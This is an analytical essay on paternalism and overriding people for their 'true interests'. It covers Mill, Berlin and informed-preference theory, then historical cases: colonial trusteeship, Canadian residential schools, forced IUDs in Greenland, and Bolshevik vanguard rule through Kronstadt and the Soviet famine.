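# Overriding people for their own good: the historical record of paternalism and vanguard rule

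## What does it mean to override people for their "true interests"?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, against that person's wishes, for that person's own good. The word comes from the Latin for father, and the model is a parent who takes matches away from a small child. Governments treat adults similarly when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or close a beach that has no lifeguard, and so do doctors who keep a bad diagnosis from a patient. Most such interference is minor, but colonial governments, revolutionary parties, psychiatrists and development planners have also reorganised whole lives, and sometimes whole societies, claiming to know better than the people themselves what they needed.

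An override is an act or policy that sets aside people's expressed wishes in the name of their interests. Expressed wishes are what people say they want, or show they want by voting, choosing, refusing or leaving. "True interests" are, in practice, what someone else says people would want, or what would be good for them, if they were informed, rational or free. Nobody can observe a true interest the way they can hear a refusal, so every override rests on one party's judgement about another, and that judgement is sometimes correct.

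### Soft and hard, means and ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good. All three conditions have awkward cases. A wife who hides the sleeping pills from her suicidal husband acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. Legislatures usually have several reasons for a law, so few laws would meet the third condition, which allows only one.

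A soft paternalist interferes with a choice only when it is uninformed or not competent. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) writes that the soft paternalist will restrict an action only if the person did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way. A hard paternalist also interferes with informed, competent choices. The standard illustration comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone starting across an unsafe bridge with no time for a warning. A bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty is doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill allowed only a warning, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or too agitated to reflect. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even if he knew the bridge was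 unsafe.

Overrides also differ in whether they correct how people pursue their own goals (means) or replace the goals themselves (ends). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man about to jump from a window. If he believes he will float gently to the ground, he is mistaken about a fact, and stopping him serves his own purpose. But if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, he is making a value judgement, and only someone willing to overrule his values has grounds to stop him. Similarly, a seat belt law corrects the means of a driver who prefers safety to convenience but never buckles up, while a helmet law overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair to a lower risk of death.

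Both hard and soft paternalism can concern either means or ends. A seat-belt law is hard paternalism when it binds a competent driver who knows the statistics, although it may concern only means. Restraining a severely depressed person from suicide for a few days concerns ends, and is soft if the depression has disabled the person's judgement. Interference is easiest to defend when it is soft and confined to means, and hardest when it replaces the considered goals of competent adults. An authority that wants to interfere therefore has a motive to call people ignorant or incompetent, and to claim that it is helping them reach their goals when it actually disagrees with those goals.

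### Mill's two arguments

Mill held that society may use force against a member of "a civilized community" only to prevent harm to others. The word "civilized" left room for an exception that colonial rulers would use. Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign" in matters that concern only himself. He had two different reasons for this, and they fail under different conditions.

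One argument against overriding people is that they usually know their own interests best. Mill argued that people care far more about their own well-being than strangers do, and that society's interest in any one of them is slight and indirect. He added that "the most ordinary man or woman" has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances that no outsider can approach. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists this as the argument from paternalistic distance, or the best-judge argument. "Distance" fits because decision-makers further removed from a person tend to know and care less about them.

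The claim that people know and care more about their own interests than outsiders do is an empirical generalisation, and it has exceptions. Gerald Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that such an argument from utility can establish a presumption against interference but never an absolute ban. The presumption would give way if a particular outsider knew more than the person and cared as much. If officials can identify in advance the rare cases where interference does more good than harm, they should interfere in those cases. If they cannot, a flat prohibition may work better than case-by-case judgement. The argument therefore depends partly on how often people who confidently overrode others turned out to be right, which philosophy cannot determine.

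Mill's other reason holds no matter who knows best. He wrote that a man's own way of arranging his life is best because "it is his own mode", not because the plan is better in itself. On this view, choosing for oneself is part of what makes a life go well, so an outsider who picked a better career for you would still have taken something from you. Mill tied this to the German scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that the purpose of a human life was "the highest and most harmonious development of his powers". People develop the power of choice by using it, and they do not use it when others decide for them.

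The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that Mill had confused two claims, that coercion is bad in itself and that originality and independent character grow only in free conditions. History does not obviously support the second. Berlin, following the Victorian critic James Fitzjames Stephen, noted that love of truth and "fiery individualism" have flourished among strict Scottish Calvinists and under military discipline. This seems right. It weakens the claim about character, but not the simpler idea that a life someone else has chosen for you is less your own.

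### How coercion comes to look like freedom

Mill's opponents could accept that freedom matters and still defend compulsion if they could show that compulsion makes people free. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) traced how thinkers arrived at that position. He distinguished negative liberty, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The two sound similar, but Berlin argued that the idea of positive liberty had come, "not always by logically reputable steps", to justify compulsion.

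The series starts with a divided self. If I can be my own master, I can also be a slave to my passions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a smoker who drives out of her way to reach the tobacconist before it closes, knowing that the detour will make her miss a train she cares about. No one obstructs her, yet she feels controlled by her craving, and part of her wants to be rid of it. Few people would dispute this first step, since the experience is ordinary.

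The next step in the argument is to rank the two desires. The wish to catch the train belongs to the rational, reflective part of the person, so that part is the "higher" or "real" self, and the craving belongs to a lower self that needs discipline. Some writers then expanded the real self from a part of the person to a tribe, church, state or class that the person belonged to. The argument doesn't require this last step, but political versions often include it.

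An authority then speaks for the real self. If correct reasoning leads everyone to the same answers, and some people reason better than others, the wise can work out what your real self wants even when you cannot. Berlin's main example was the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, on whose view "the sage knows you better than you know yourself". Lenin's party later took a similar position towards the workers. Berlin thought Immanuel Kant's philosophy allowed the same reasoning, although Kant had called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable. Kant accepted that a law takes away none of your rational freedom if you would approve it as a rational being. But a ruler deciding what you would approve "can only consult my own reason", meaning the ruler's. If you object, the ruler takes your objection as a sign that you are not being rational, rather than as evidence that the policy is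 mistaken.

Last, the authority denies that it is coercing anyone. It claims that the real self wills the policy, so a person forced to comply is "truly" free even while resisting with all their strength. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". He distinguished it from plain paternalism, in which people are coerced for the sake of something, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were better informed. He thought this possible and at times justifiable. A paternalist admits to overriding people and so owes them a justification, which the authority avoids by saying that they have really chosen the policy. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* illustrates the difference with fluoride in drinking water. Officials who add it against the population's wishes, to prevent tooth decay, are paternalists, but they need not claim that it makes anyone freer.

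The renaming is older than Fichte. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the citizens as a body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, their common will as members of the state, and that such a person "will be forced to be free". He also described acting on appetite alone as slavery and obeying a self-imposed law as liberty. Rousseau's sovereign in these chapters is the whole body of citizens, so the passage does not give power to a wise minority. But it does supply the idea that people can refuse what they really will, and that forcing them then serves their real will.

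Berlin found four assumptions behind the idea of overriding people for their "true interests": that everyone has one true purpose, rational self-direction; that the ends of all rational beings fit into a single harmonious pattern, which some people see better than others; that conflict arises only from unreason; and that fully rational people would obey the same laws and so be wholly free. He doubted that any of them could be demonstrated. The argument depends most on the second, because if reasonable people can want incompatible things, a ruler's reason, however good, cannot replace the subject's.

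### What Berlin's critics reject

Several philosophers have replied that Berlin's argument applies to only some ideas of positive liberty. Charles Taylor, in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, complained that opponents of positive liberty attack its extreme, totalitarian variants. Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, lists different things that have been called positive liberty: options that people can actually exercise, collective self-determination, psychological self-government and self-realisation. A person could want everybody to have more options they can actually exercise without holding any theory of a real self.

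The philosopher John Christman began to develop the most precise reply in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991). He accepts that people can be unfree on the inside, but rejects the ranking step, in which the free self becomes the one that wants the right things. He holds that freedom depends on how a desire was formed, not on its content, so his view gives an authority no list of rational ends to enforce. On this view, a woman who follows her family's strict religious doctrine is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. But if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them up, she is free, even though she has chosen subservience. Forcing her to live differently cannot make her freer in either case, because force does not improve how her desires were formed.

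This account stops a state from calling coercion freedom, while still treating the smoker as unfree. A state that cared about how desires form might still be tempted to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might spend taxes on public enlightenment or subsidise some activities to keep options open, and that liberals could object that this takes money people would have spent differently. Someone must also decide which desires came from manipulation, and an official who dislikes the woman's religion may decide that all its followers were indoctrinated.

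Berlin was closer to these critics than his reputation suggests. He later called positive liberty "a valid universal goal" and said his complaint was that rulers had historically perverted it more often, and with worse results, than negative liberty. As the Open University stresses, this is a claim about what happened, which could have been otherwise. In a 1962 television interview, printed in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he allowed that people must have some goods, such as security or peace, whether they want them or not. "Still, curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom," he added. *Against 'engineers of human souls'*, a study of his early political writings, finds that he worried not only about dictators but also about technocratic management in Western democracies, where experts rarely claim to be liberating anyone.

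### What would a fully informed person want?

A more modest claim, which doesn't rely on the idea of a real self, is that people would not resist if they knew what the authority knows. Philosophers have turned this into a test. On the informed-preference view, what is good for a person is what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them correctly. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton each defended a version of this view. Railton usefully refined the test by asking what a fully informed person would want for their present, less informed self. A wine expert might want a rare bottle for herself but see no point in giving one to the novice she used to be.

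The informed-preference test is attractive because its standard seems to belong to the person being judged. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes overriders who hold that someone's judgements are mistaken by a standard within that person's own evaluative outlook, including their "true" or "ideal" self, from overriders who apply a standard from outside it. The informed-preference test is meant to use a standard from within, which would let someone criticise another person's ends as well as their means without simply imposing different ones.

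It is hard to find out what a person would want if fully informed, because that version of the person does not exist and cannot be asked. The actual person can answer, but the overrider has already decided to doubt what they say. Somebody else must therefore estimate, and must decide many things that the test leaves open, including which facts are relevant, how long the reflection lasts, which errors of reasoning to correct, and which of the person's loyalties and habits to leave in place. A peasant's attachment to a particular field, for example, might be a prejudice that better information would dissolve, or one of the values that the informed peasant would reason from. Two careful estimators could disagree, and each would be inclined to fill the gaps with their own values. Mill's point about distance also applies, because the estimator needs knowledge of feelings and circumstances that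 outsiders tend to lack. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, describes the danger as putting a hypothetical self ahead of the actual one. Some designers of AI systems have proposed a related standard, extrapolated preferences.

Sometimes nobody has to guess what a person would choose if he knew more. Once the bystander has got the man off the bridge, he can tell him about the rotten planks and see what he does. Giving people the information and asking them again carries out a small part of the test in practice, and it leaves the decision with them. An authority that could do this but relies on an estimate instead should explain why.

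### Which cases count, and how to judge them

A historical case counts as paternalism here if the stated reason for overriding people was at least partly their own good. This test is looser than the encyclopedia's "only" because governments almost never act from a single motive. It relies on stated reasons because private intentions often can't be recovered. It excludes pollution controls, which protect other people, and plunder that nobody claimed would benefit its victims. It also excludes bans that rest purely on the wrongness of an act, but includes bans meant to save people from corrupting themselves. "Nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension that they can easily leave, are excluded because they don't override anyone's refusal.

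The rule includes cases where people only pretended to act for others' good, so it may make paternalism look worse than it is when people practise it sincerely. But people facing a new override usually have only the stated reason to go on, so the relevant comparison is with all the cases in which someone gave such a reason, honestly or not. Good evidence that the benevolence was a pretext is relevant to explaining why an override failed.

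Judging how an override turned out requires more than one standard. The most generous to the overrider is whether the policy brought the health, prosperity or liberation that its supporters promised. If it did not, it failed by a standard they chose themselves. But rulers can choose easy targets, and a policy may meet its target while doing great damage elsewhere.

Later endorsement by the people who were overridden partly addresses this, since they know the damage at first hand. Many overriders have promised that it would come. Fichte said education must work so that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". But people in power can manufacture endorsement, and those who have died cannot give it. Berlin observed that a tyrant who conditions his subjects into losing their original wishes will have made them feel free, and Rousseau that slaves lose in their chains "even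 the desire of escaping from them". So it matters who was asked, when, and whether they could safely have said no.

The remaining yardstick is whether the override violated rights, whatever its outcome. Arneson distinguishes the objection that paternalism does more harm than good from the objection that it violates a right of autonomy even when it does good. Kant's followers consider the second objection decisive. Berlin argued that paternalism insults people who think of themselves as entitled to run their own lives, and that they may prefer bad government by their equals to good government by their betters. But if every interference with autonomy counted as a violation, all overrides would fail by definition, from seat-belt laws to prison camps. The yardstick is useful for distinguishing cases only if it is limited to graver violations, such as killing, torture, confinement without a fair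 hearing, or the forcible removal of children.

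## Did colonial trusteeship serve the people it governed?

Trusteeship is the doctrine that a colonial power governs a people for their benefit until they can govern themselves. Mill defended a version of it in *On Liberty*, although he generally opposed forcing people for their own good. He compared "backward" societies to children. Walford's *On Liberty, Despotism and Suppression* quotes his claim that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians". Mill required the despot to aim at improving them and to succeed.

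The second condition is strict, since good intentions do not excuse a ruler who fails. But Mill did not say who would check whether a ruler had met it. He thought despotism should end once people had become "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion", and a despot who bans free discussion will have trouble telling when people have reached that point. Mill also had a stake in the question, because he worked for more than thirty years at the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858.

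After the First World War, the victors wrote trusteeship into international law for the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations applied to "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and placed these peoples under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". It included no test for when a people could stand alone. The wishes of some former Ottoman communities were to be a principal consideration in choosing the power that would rule them, but Africans and Pacific islanders got no such promise. A permanent commission reviewed each power's rule using annual reports that the power itself had written.

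Frederick Lugard, a former British governor of Nigeria, set out the doctrine for administrators in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). The book became their handbook across tropical Africa, according to Ezekwem, in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa, by Frederick John Dealtry Lugard*. The "dual mandate" was to develop Africa's resources for the benefit of both Africans and Europeans. Lugard wanted officials to co-operate with native rulers, but he also listed acts of government that he said no African chief would willingly accept. They included banning slave-raiding and protecting peasants from their own rulers, but also imposing taxes and disposing of "unused lands or minerals". He described the whole list as enforcing good government and safeguarding natural resources. People whom the British protected from slave raiders did benefit, but it is less clear what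 they gained when an official classed their land as unused.

### Compulsory boarding schools

Canada extended tutelage to family life through residential schools, which were boarding schools for Indigenous children. Officials treated both parents and children as unfit to choose. The federal government funded the 139 schools and churches ran them, and about 150,000 children attended. The schools were meant to educate the children and replace their culture with a European one, and the churches also wanted converts. Feir (2013), in *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy*, quotes the Anglican Church describing itself, as late as 1960, as "the appropriate voice of peoples slowly emerging into community consciousness".

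A 1920 amendment to the Indian Act required every physically able Indian child aged seven to fifteen to attend whichever school officials designated. If that was a boarding school, truancy officers could take the child by force and courts could fine or jail the parents. Some parents hid their children or physically resisted the government's agent. After 1945, parents who refused to send their children to school could also lose a monthly family allowance. Officials later justified many placements as child welfare, and by the 1950s and 1960s they classed 40 to 75 percent of boarders as neglected. Feir notes that many of these children may have been well cared for by families whose customs the officials misunderstood.

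Staff generally made the children speak English and punished them for using their own languages, sometimes with beatings that left permanent scars. Many children did not see their families for years. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which published its final report in 2015, identified 3,200 deaths. For about a third of them, neither the government nor the school had recorded the child's name. More recent research puts the toll at 4,100 or more, according to CJME. The commission's chair, Murray Sinclair, thought it might be as high as 6,000 (Babych, *New details about missing children in TRC final report*, 2015). More than 30,000 former pupils have received settlements for abuse, according to Ricochet's *Truth and reconciliation 5 years 3,000 pages 94 recommendations*.

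The death count does not show how many of the children would have died at home, where tuberculosis was also common, but the commission had direct evidence that many deaths were avoidable. CTV News reported in *Aboriginal children at residential schools often buried in unmarked graves* that the commission found the government never set adequate health and safety standards and barely enforced the few it had, because it was determined to keep costs low. The Tyee (2025), reviewing the same record, concluded that officials knew how bad the schools were and repeatedly ignored the consequences. Interior Department investigations published in 2022 and 2024 also documented hundreds of deaths at boarding schools in the United States, which had served as Canada's model.

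### Did former pupils gain anything?

Feir, an economist, tried to measure how the Canadian schools affected people's later lives. Simply comparing former boarders with other Indigenous adults doesn't isolate the schools' effect, because the boarders in a 1991 survey were nearly ten years older on average and officials had tended to pick children from more traditional homes. In that survey, 39 percent of former boarders had jobs, against 49 percent of other Indigenous adults, and the boarders were about twice as likely to take part in traditional activities. Without adjusting for age and background, these figures would suggest that the schools brought no economic benefit and did no cultural harm.

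To separate the two, Feir relied on the Catholic Church's resistance to school closures, which kept some children in boarding schools for reasons unrelated to the children themselves. When the government began closing the schools after 1945, the Church fought hardest where it had few other parishes and schools nearby, so enrolment fell faster in areas where many non-Indigenous Catholics lived. Feir used this difference to compare age groups within the same communities. The method works only if the local Catholic share did not affect Indigenous people's prospects in some other way over the same years, for instance by changing how quickly discrimination declined.

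Her estimates reverse the simple comparison. Boarding made people about 15 percentage points more likely to have a job and 16 points less likely to rely on government transfers. Even among those who reached high school, it raised graduation by 17 points. It also made people 16 points more likely to live outside Indigenous communities, 10 points less likely to take part in traditional activities and 8 points less likely to speak an Indigenous language at home. The last effect is large, because fewer than one in five people in the sample did so. Gregg (2018), in *The Long-Term Effects of American Indian Boarding Schools*, found a similar pattern in the United States. Reservations that had sent a larger share of pupils to boarding schools went on to have higher incomes, higher graduation rates and more people who spoke only English.

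These gains are probably real for the people surveyed, but the survey left out prisoners and homeless people, and it could not include pupils who had died. At the schools with the highest rates of abuse claims, the economic benefit disappeared, although that result rests on only about 70 people. In *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education*, Feir (2015) found that children whose mothers had boarded had better health but did worse at school.

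The gains also depend on what boarding replaced. Day schools on reserves were short of money and employed unqualified teachers, and for many children a boarding school was the only way to get a high-school education. Many Indigenous parents wanted their children educated, but few asked for boarding schools. Feir's study compares the options the government provided, so it cannot show how the children would have done at a decent school near home. Judging the override requires that comparison, because a government that offers parents only bad alternatives can make almost any compulsory scheme look beneficial.

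### Contraception in Greenland

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, when it became a province of Denmark. In the 1960s its health service, which the Danish state ran, began fitting women and girls with intrauterine devices (IUDs), often without their consent. Denmark and Greenland jointly commissioned an investigation, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed the official reasoning from the archives.

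Danish policy was to modernise Greenland and raise its standard of living. In 1964 a government committee reported that the birth rate had risen by 30 percent in ten years. It expected the extra people to be useful as workers, but warned that growth would delay its targets for education, health care and housing. It recommended family planning to reduce "unwanted pregnancies", and assumed that the children of unmarried mothers, and of married women with large families, were more often unwanted. Jensen and colleagues found that this assumption came from Denmark, where experts then favoured planned children in nuclear families. Officials applied it to Greenland although families there lived differently, and inferred what women wanted from their marital status and number of children instead of asking them.

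After a trial in 1966 and 1967, the authorities approved the IUD for general use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Repairing and Re-pairing* (2026) reports that by the end of 1970 doctors had fitted IUDs in at least 4,070 women and girls, roughly half of those of childbearing age, and that some were only 12. The birth rate fell from 52.6 per 1,000 inhabitants in 1960 to 19.1 in 1973, and a Danish minister told parliament in 1975 that the IUD was probably the main cause. For years afterwards, politicians and officials described the fall as a success, which it was if judged only by whether the policy reached its goal.

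The law did not require explicit consent at the time, and staff assumed that a woman who came to the clinic had agreed. A former minister for Greenland told the investigators he could see how communication failed when a Danish doctor faced a girl of 12 or 13 and neither spoke the other's language. Most of the 354 women who testified said they had not consented. They described 410 fittings and reported ill effects from 349 of them, including severe pain, infections and infertility. Some said doctors had refused to take the device out. These women came forward themselves, so their experiences may not be typical. Patient files also record women who asked for contraception. Nobody knows how many of the fittings were against the woman's wishes.

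The two governments apologised in 2025. On 27 August 2026 Denmark's parliament passed a law that pays each affected woman 300,000 kroner, about $46,800. Roughly 4,500 women are eligible, according to Noviny.sk's *Dánsko odškodní tisíce grónskych žien* (2026). Baker's *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (2026) reports that Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, a Greenlandic member of the Danish parliament, complained that people had died waiting in the year between the apology and the law.

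The day after the vote, Greenland's government published two reports from an expert panel that had split over whether the practice was genocide. Jacobsen and Barsoe (2026) report that both pairs of experts found violations of the women's human rights. One pair found no evidence that anyone had intended to destroy the Greenlandic population. The other pair did not conclude that genocide had happened, but thought a court with all the evidence might. They also saw reason to believe that Denmark had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, having learned of the risk as early as 1969. Greenland's government now plans a reconciliation commission.

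### Compared with what?

Defenders of colonial rule also have evidence. Greenland's population was growing because living conditions and health care had improved, as AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls* (2026) notes. Lugard could point to courts and the suppression of slave-raiding. Some historians credit the boarding schools with producing an educated elite who spent their careers fighting for Indigenous rights.

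It is hard to say how much of this people owe to colonial rule, because we cannot observe the same society without it. Comparing a colony before and after colonial rule credits the ruler with changes that were happening in much of the world. Japan and Siam, which no European power colonised, also built modern schools and hospitals. Comparing colonies with places that stayed independent has the same problem as comparing boarders with other children, because empires did not pick territories at random. Empires also moved borders and deposed rulers, which changed the neighbouring societies that might serve as a comparison. The effect on institutions is especially uncertain. Feir cites research suggesting that American Indian reservations do best economically when their formal institutions grow out of traditional culture, and weakening that culture was one of the boarding schools' aims.

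Even if colonial rule improved health or schooling overall, that would not justify everything done under it. Greenland's health service, for example, could have treated disease without fitting IUDs in girls who had not agreed to them. A colonial service is usually best compared with the same service offered to people who could refuse it.

We can better judge whether rulers meant well by what they did when the people's benefit conflicted with their own, since neither good nor bad results reveal intentions. Lugard assumed in his dual mandate that the two would rarely conflict. In Canada they did, and the government chose low costs over the children's safety. The churches' motives were more mixed. Many missionaries sincerely believed they were saving souls, but when the government wanted to close the schools, its officials suspected the churches of admitting children whom nobody considered neglected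 in order to keep the schools open.

Danish policy in Greenland looks more like sincere benevolence, or at least much less like extraction. Fewer births helped Danish officials reach the modernisation targets they had set, but those targets were for Greenlanders' own housing, schools and health care. The officials still left Greenland's elected council out of the decisions. Residents of Ittoqqortoormiit, a remote eastern settlement, told ministry officials that doctors there were pushing IUDs too hard, but Jensen and colleagues found no sign that anyone responded.

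## What happened when revolutionary parties ruled in the workers' name?

Unlike colonial officials, who ruled as outsiders, revolutionary parties claimed to speak for the people they overrode. A vanguard party is a revolutionary party that claims to understand a class's interests better than the class does and to rule on its behalf. Vladimir Lenin laid the groundwork for this idea in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), fifteen years before his Bolshevik party took power in Russia. He wrote that workers on their own could develop "only trade union consciousness", the conviction that they should form unions, fight employers and press the government for labour laws. In his account, they would not see that their interests conflicted with the whole political and economic system. Educated people from the propertied classes, including Marx, had worked that out, and socialists had to bring it to the workers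 "from without".

Part of Lenin's reason was that bourgeois ideas were older and better developed than socialist ones, and their supporters had far more means of spreading them, so a workers' movement left to itself would drift towards them. He was arguing against the "Economists", Russian socialists who concentrated on wages and conditions and expected politics to follow. O'Toole complains that these passages have been very useful to people who want to portray Lenin as an elitist. Lenin did add that workers could become theorists themselves, and in 1902 he had only the power to persuade. But he also insisted that there was "no middle course" between bourgeois and socialist ideology. On this view, a worker who preferred a pay rise to a revolution was under the employers' influence, whatever reasons the worker gave.

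The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukacs (1920) made the idea more exact in *Class Consciousness*, defining class consciousness as the thoughts and feelings people would have if they could fully assess their situation and the interests arising from it. A theorist "imputes" these thoughts to a class based on its position in the economy, so they are "neither the sum nor the average" of what its members think, and no survey of workers could refute them. This resembles the informed-preference test, but it assigns one rational response to everybody in the same economic position. Lukacs also made the Communist Party the judge of that response when he called it the organised form of correct class consciousness. He accused "opportunists" of confusing workers' actual thoughts with their class consciousness. Decades later he criticised his own account as too intellectual, and said it would have taken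 a miracle for imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice.

Marx never used the term "false consciousness" for a theory of what workers believe, though people often apply it to workers' beliefs and credit it to him. McCarney (2005) writes in *Ideology and False Consciousness* that the phrase does not occur in Marx's work, which is almost right. It appears in *The Knight of Noble Consciousness* (1854), where Marx mocks a fellow exile, August Willich, for accusing him of bad faith. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels used it in a private letter in 1893, ten years after Marx's death. According to McCarney, Engels was describing a thinker who doesn't know the real motives behind his own ideas, which is much narrower than a whole class misunderstanding its interests.

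### Socialists who saw the danger

Some of Lenin's sharpest early critics were themselves revolutionary Marxists. In *Our Political Tasks* (1904), Leon Trotsky warned that Lenin's methods would lead the party organisation to substitute itself for the party, then the Central Committee to substitute itself for the organisation, and finally a dictator to substitute himself for the Central Committee. Trotsky accepted that workers had objective interests and that Marxists could identify them, but he argued that a party could not act on interests the workers had yet to recognise. He compared doing so to cashing a cheque at "the bank of history". The party could count only on the workers' "conscious organised will", and its job was to help them develop that will through their own struggles and mistakes.

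The Polish-born socialist Rosa Luxemburg argued in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* (1904), also published as *Leninism or Marxism?*, that a powerful central leadership would learn too slowly. She wrote that a revolutionary movement's errors are "infinitely more fruitful than the infallibility of the cleverest Central Committee". In her account, the most important changes in Russian socialist tactics over the previous decade had followed unplanned events, such as the St Petersburg strike of 1896 and the Rostov general strike of 1903, and party leaders had contributed little to these changes. She thought leaders tend to cling to whatever worked last time, so giving them more control would strengthen the most conservative part of the movement.

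Lenin thought she had misread him. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a reply he wrote in September 1904 that was first published in 1930, he denied ever wanting the Central Committee to be the party's only active part. The power to organise local committees, which she had attacked, came from a drafting commission on which his opponents held three of the five seats. As he saw it, the quarrel was mainly about whether the minority at the party's 1903 congress had to accept the majority's decisions. He also defended secrecy on practical grounds in *What Is To Be Done?*, calling broad party democracy a "useless and harmful toy" under the tsar because open elections would help the police find the leaders.

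Those are decent answers for an illegal party whose members can leave, but not for a government. In November 1917, soon after seizing power, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote for a Constituent Assembly. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whom most peasants supported, won about 40 percent. Lenin objected that the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their candidate lists, so voters had not had a proper choice. He also argued that the soviets, elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, were a higher form of democracy, and that the revolution's interests came before the assembly's formal rights. His government dissolved the assembly in January 1918 after a single sitting.

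In *The Russian Revolution*, written in a German prison, Luxemburg replied that out-of-date lists were a reason to hold new elections. She wrote that freedom is always freedom for "the one who thinks differently". She argued on practical grounds that without elections and a free press, public life would wither until a few dozen leaders ran everything and occasionally called workers in to applaud. She still admired the revolution, blamed much of the repression on war and isolation, and expected the future to belong to Bolshevism.

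### Kronstadt, 1921

If the soviets were a higher form of democracy, workers should have been able to vote the Bolsheviks out. In spring 1918, rival socialists won elections to many provincial city soviets, and the Bolsheviks dissolved several of those they had lost. The sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, had been among the Bolsheviks' most loyal supporters in 1917. In 1921, after a wave of strikes in Petrograd, they demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot. They said the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of the workers and peasants. They also wanted free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, but did not ask for the return of the tsar or the factory owners.

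The government announced that a former tsarist general was behind the revolt. Lenin was franker, telling the party congress then in session that the sailors wanted neither the counter-revolutionaries nor Bolshevik rule. Trotsky, now head of the Red Army, told the congress that the party was entitled to its dictatorship even when this clashed with the "passing moods" of workers' democracy. He had warned against this kind of rule in 1904. His troops crossed the ice and took the fortress on 18 March. Over the following months the authorities sentenced more than 2,000 people to death and more than 6,000 to prison or forced labour, while about 8,000 fled to Finland.

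Defenders of the assault point out that foreign powers could have supplied the fortress once the ice melted, and that the Bolsheviks had barely won a civil war. That was a real military worry, but it doesn't show that the party knew the sailors' interests better than the sailors did. The sailors turned out to be right by the party's own standard on one large question, the seizure of peasants' grain. They had objected to it, and the same congress replaced it with a tax that let peasants sell their surplus. Farming recovered within a few years.

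Lenin also explained the workers' discontent by saying that the real working class had largely disappeared. War and hunger had emptied the factories, and he argued that many of the people left in them were not proletarians in Marx's sense. Alexander Shlyapnikov, a former metalworker who led an opposition group in the party, congratulated him in 1922 on being the vanguard of "a non-existing class".

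### Collectivisation and the Soviet famine

By the end of the 1920s Joseph Stalin controlled the party and had decided to merge the country's peasant farms into collectives. He promised that large mechanised farms would lift the peasants out of poverty. He also wanted cheap grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machines. In 1928 he told the Central Committee that peasants had to pay "something like a tribute" for industry. The peasants' own good was therefore only part of the official case, probably the smaller part.

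Officials said that peasants were joining collective farms voluntarily. By 1 March 1930 they had enrolled more than half of all peasant households. The next day Stalin published an article that blamed local officials for using force and said that membership must be voluntary. Peasants took him at his word and left, and by the autumn only about a fifth of households were still in collectives. Few people overridden for their own good have had such a clear chance to show what they wanted. The government responded with renewed pressure through taxes, confiscation and deportation, and by 1937 more than 90 percent of households were in collectives.

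Officials used the theory of class enemies to discount peasant resistance, blaming it on kulaks, supposedly rich peasants who exploited their neighbours. When poor peasants resisted too, officials called them "kulak henchmen", so no villager could refuse and still count as an honest peasant. The historian Lynne Viola found that the secret police recorded more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930, with about two and a half million participants, far too many for all of them to have been rich farmers. The state deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks in 1930 and 1931. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost nearly half its cattle in five years.

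Harvests failed in 1931 and 1932, but the state kept collecting grain. In January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, claiming that enemies of the government had organised the exodus. That spring the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about officials who were torturing villagers to find hidden grain. Stalin answered that these grain growers were in effect waging a quiet war against Soviet power. By then he explained protest, flight and even starvation as hostility to the government, so none of them could show him that the policy was hurting peasants.

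The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put the deaths at 5.5 to 6.5 million, and the demographer Oleh Wolowyna at 8.7 million. The estimates differ mainly because local offices stopped recording many births and deaths, so researchers have to make assumptions about how many went unrecorded. Ukraine lost the most people, probably 3.5 to 4 million, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation or was willing to let peasants of any nationality die in order to get their grain.

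### The Great Leap Forward

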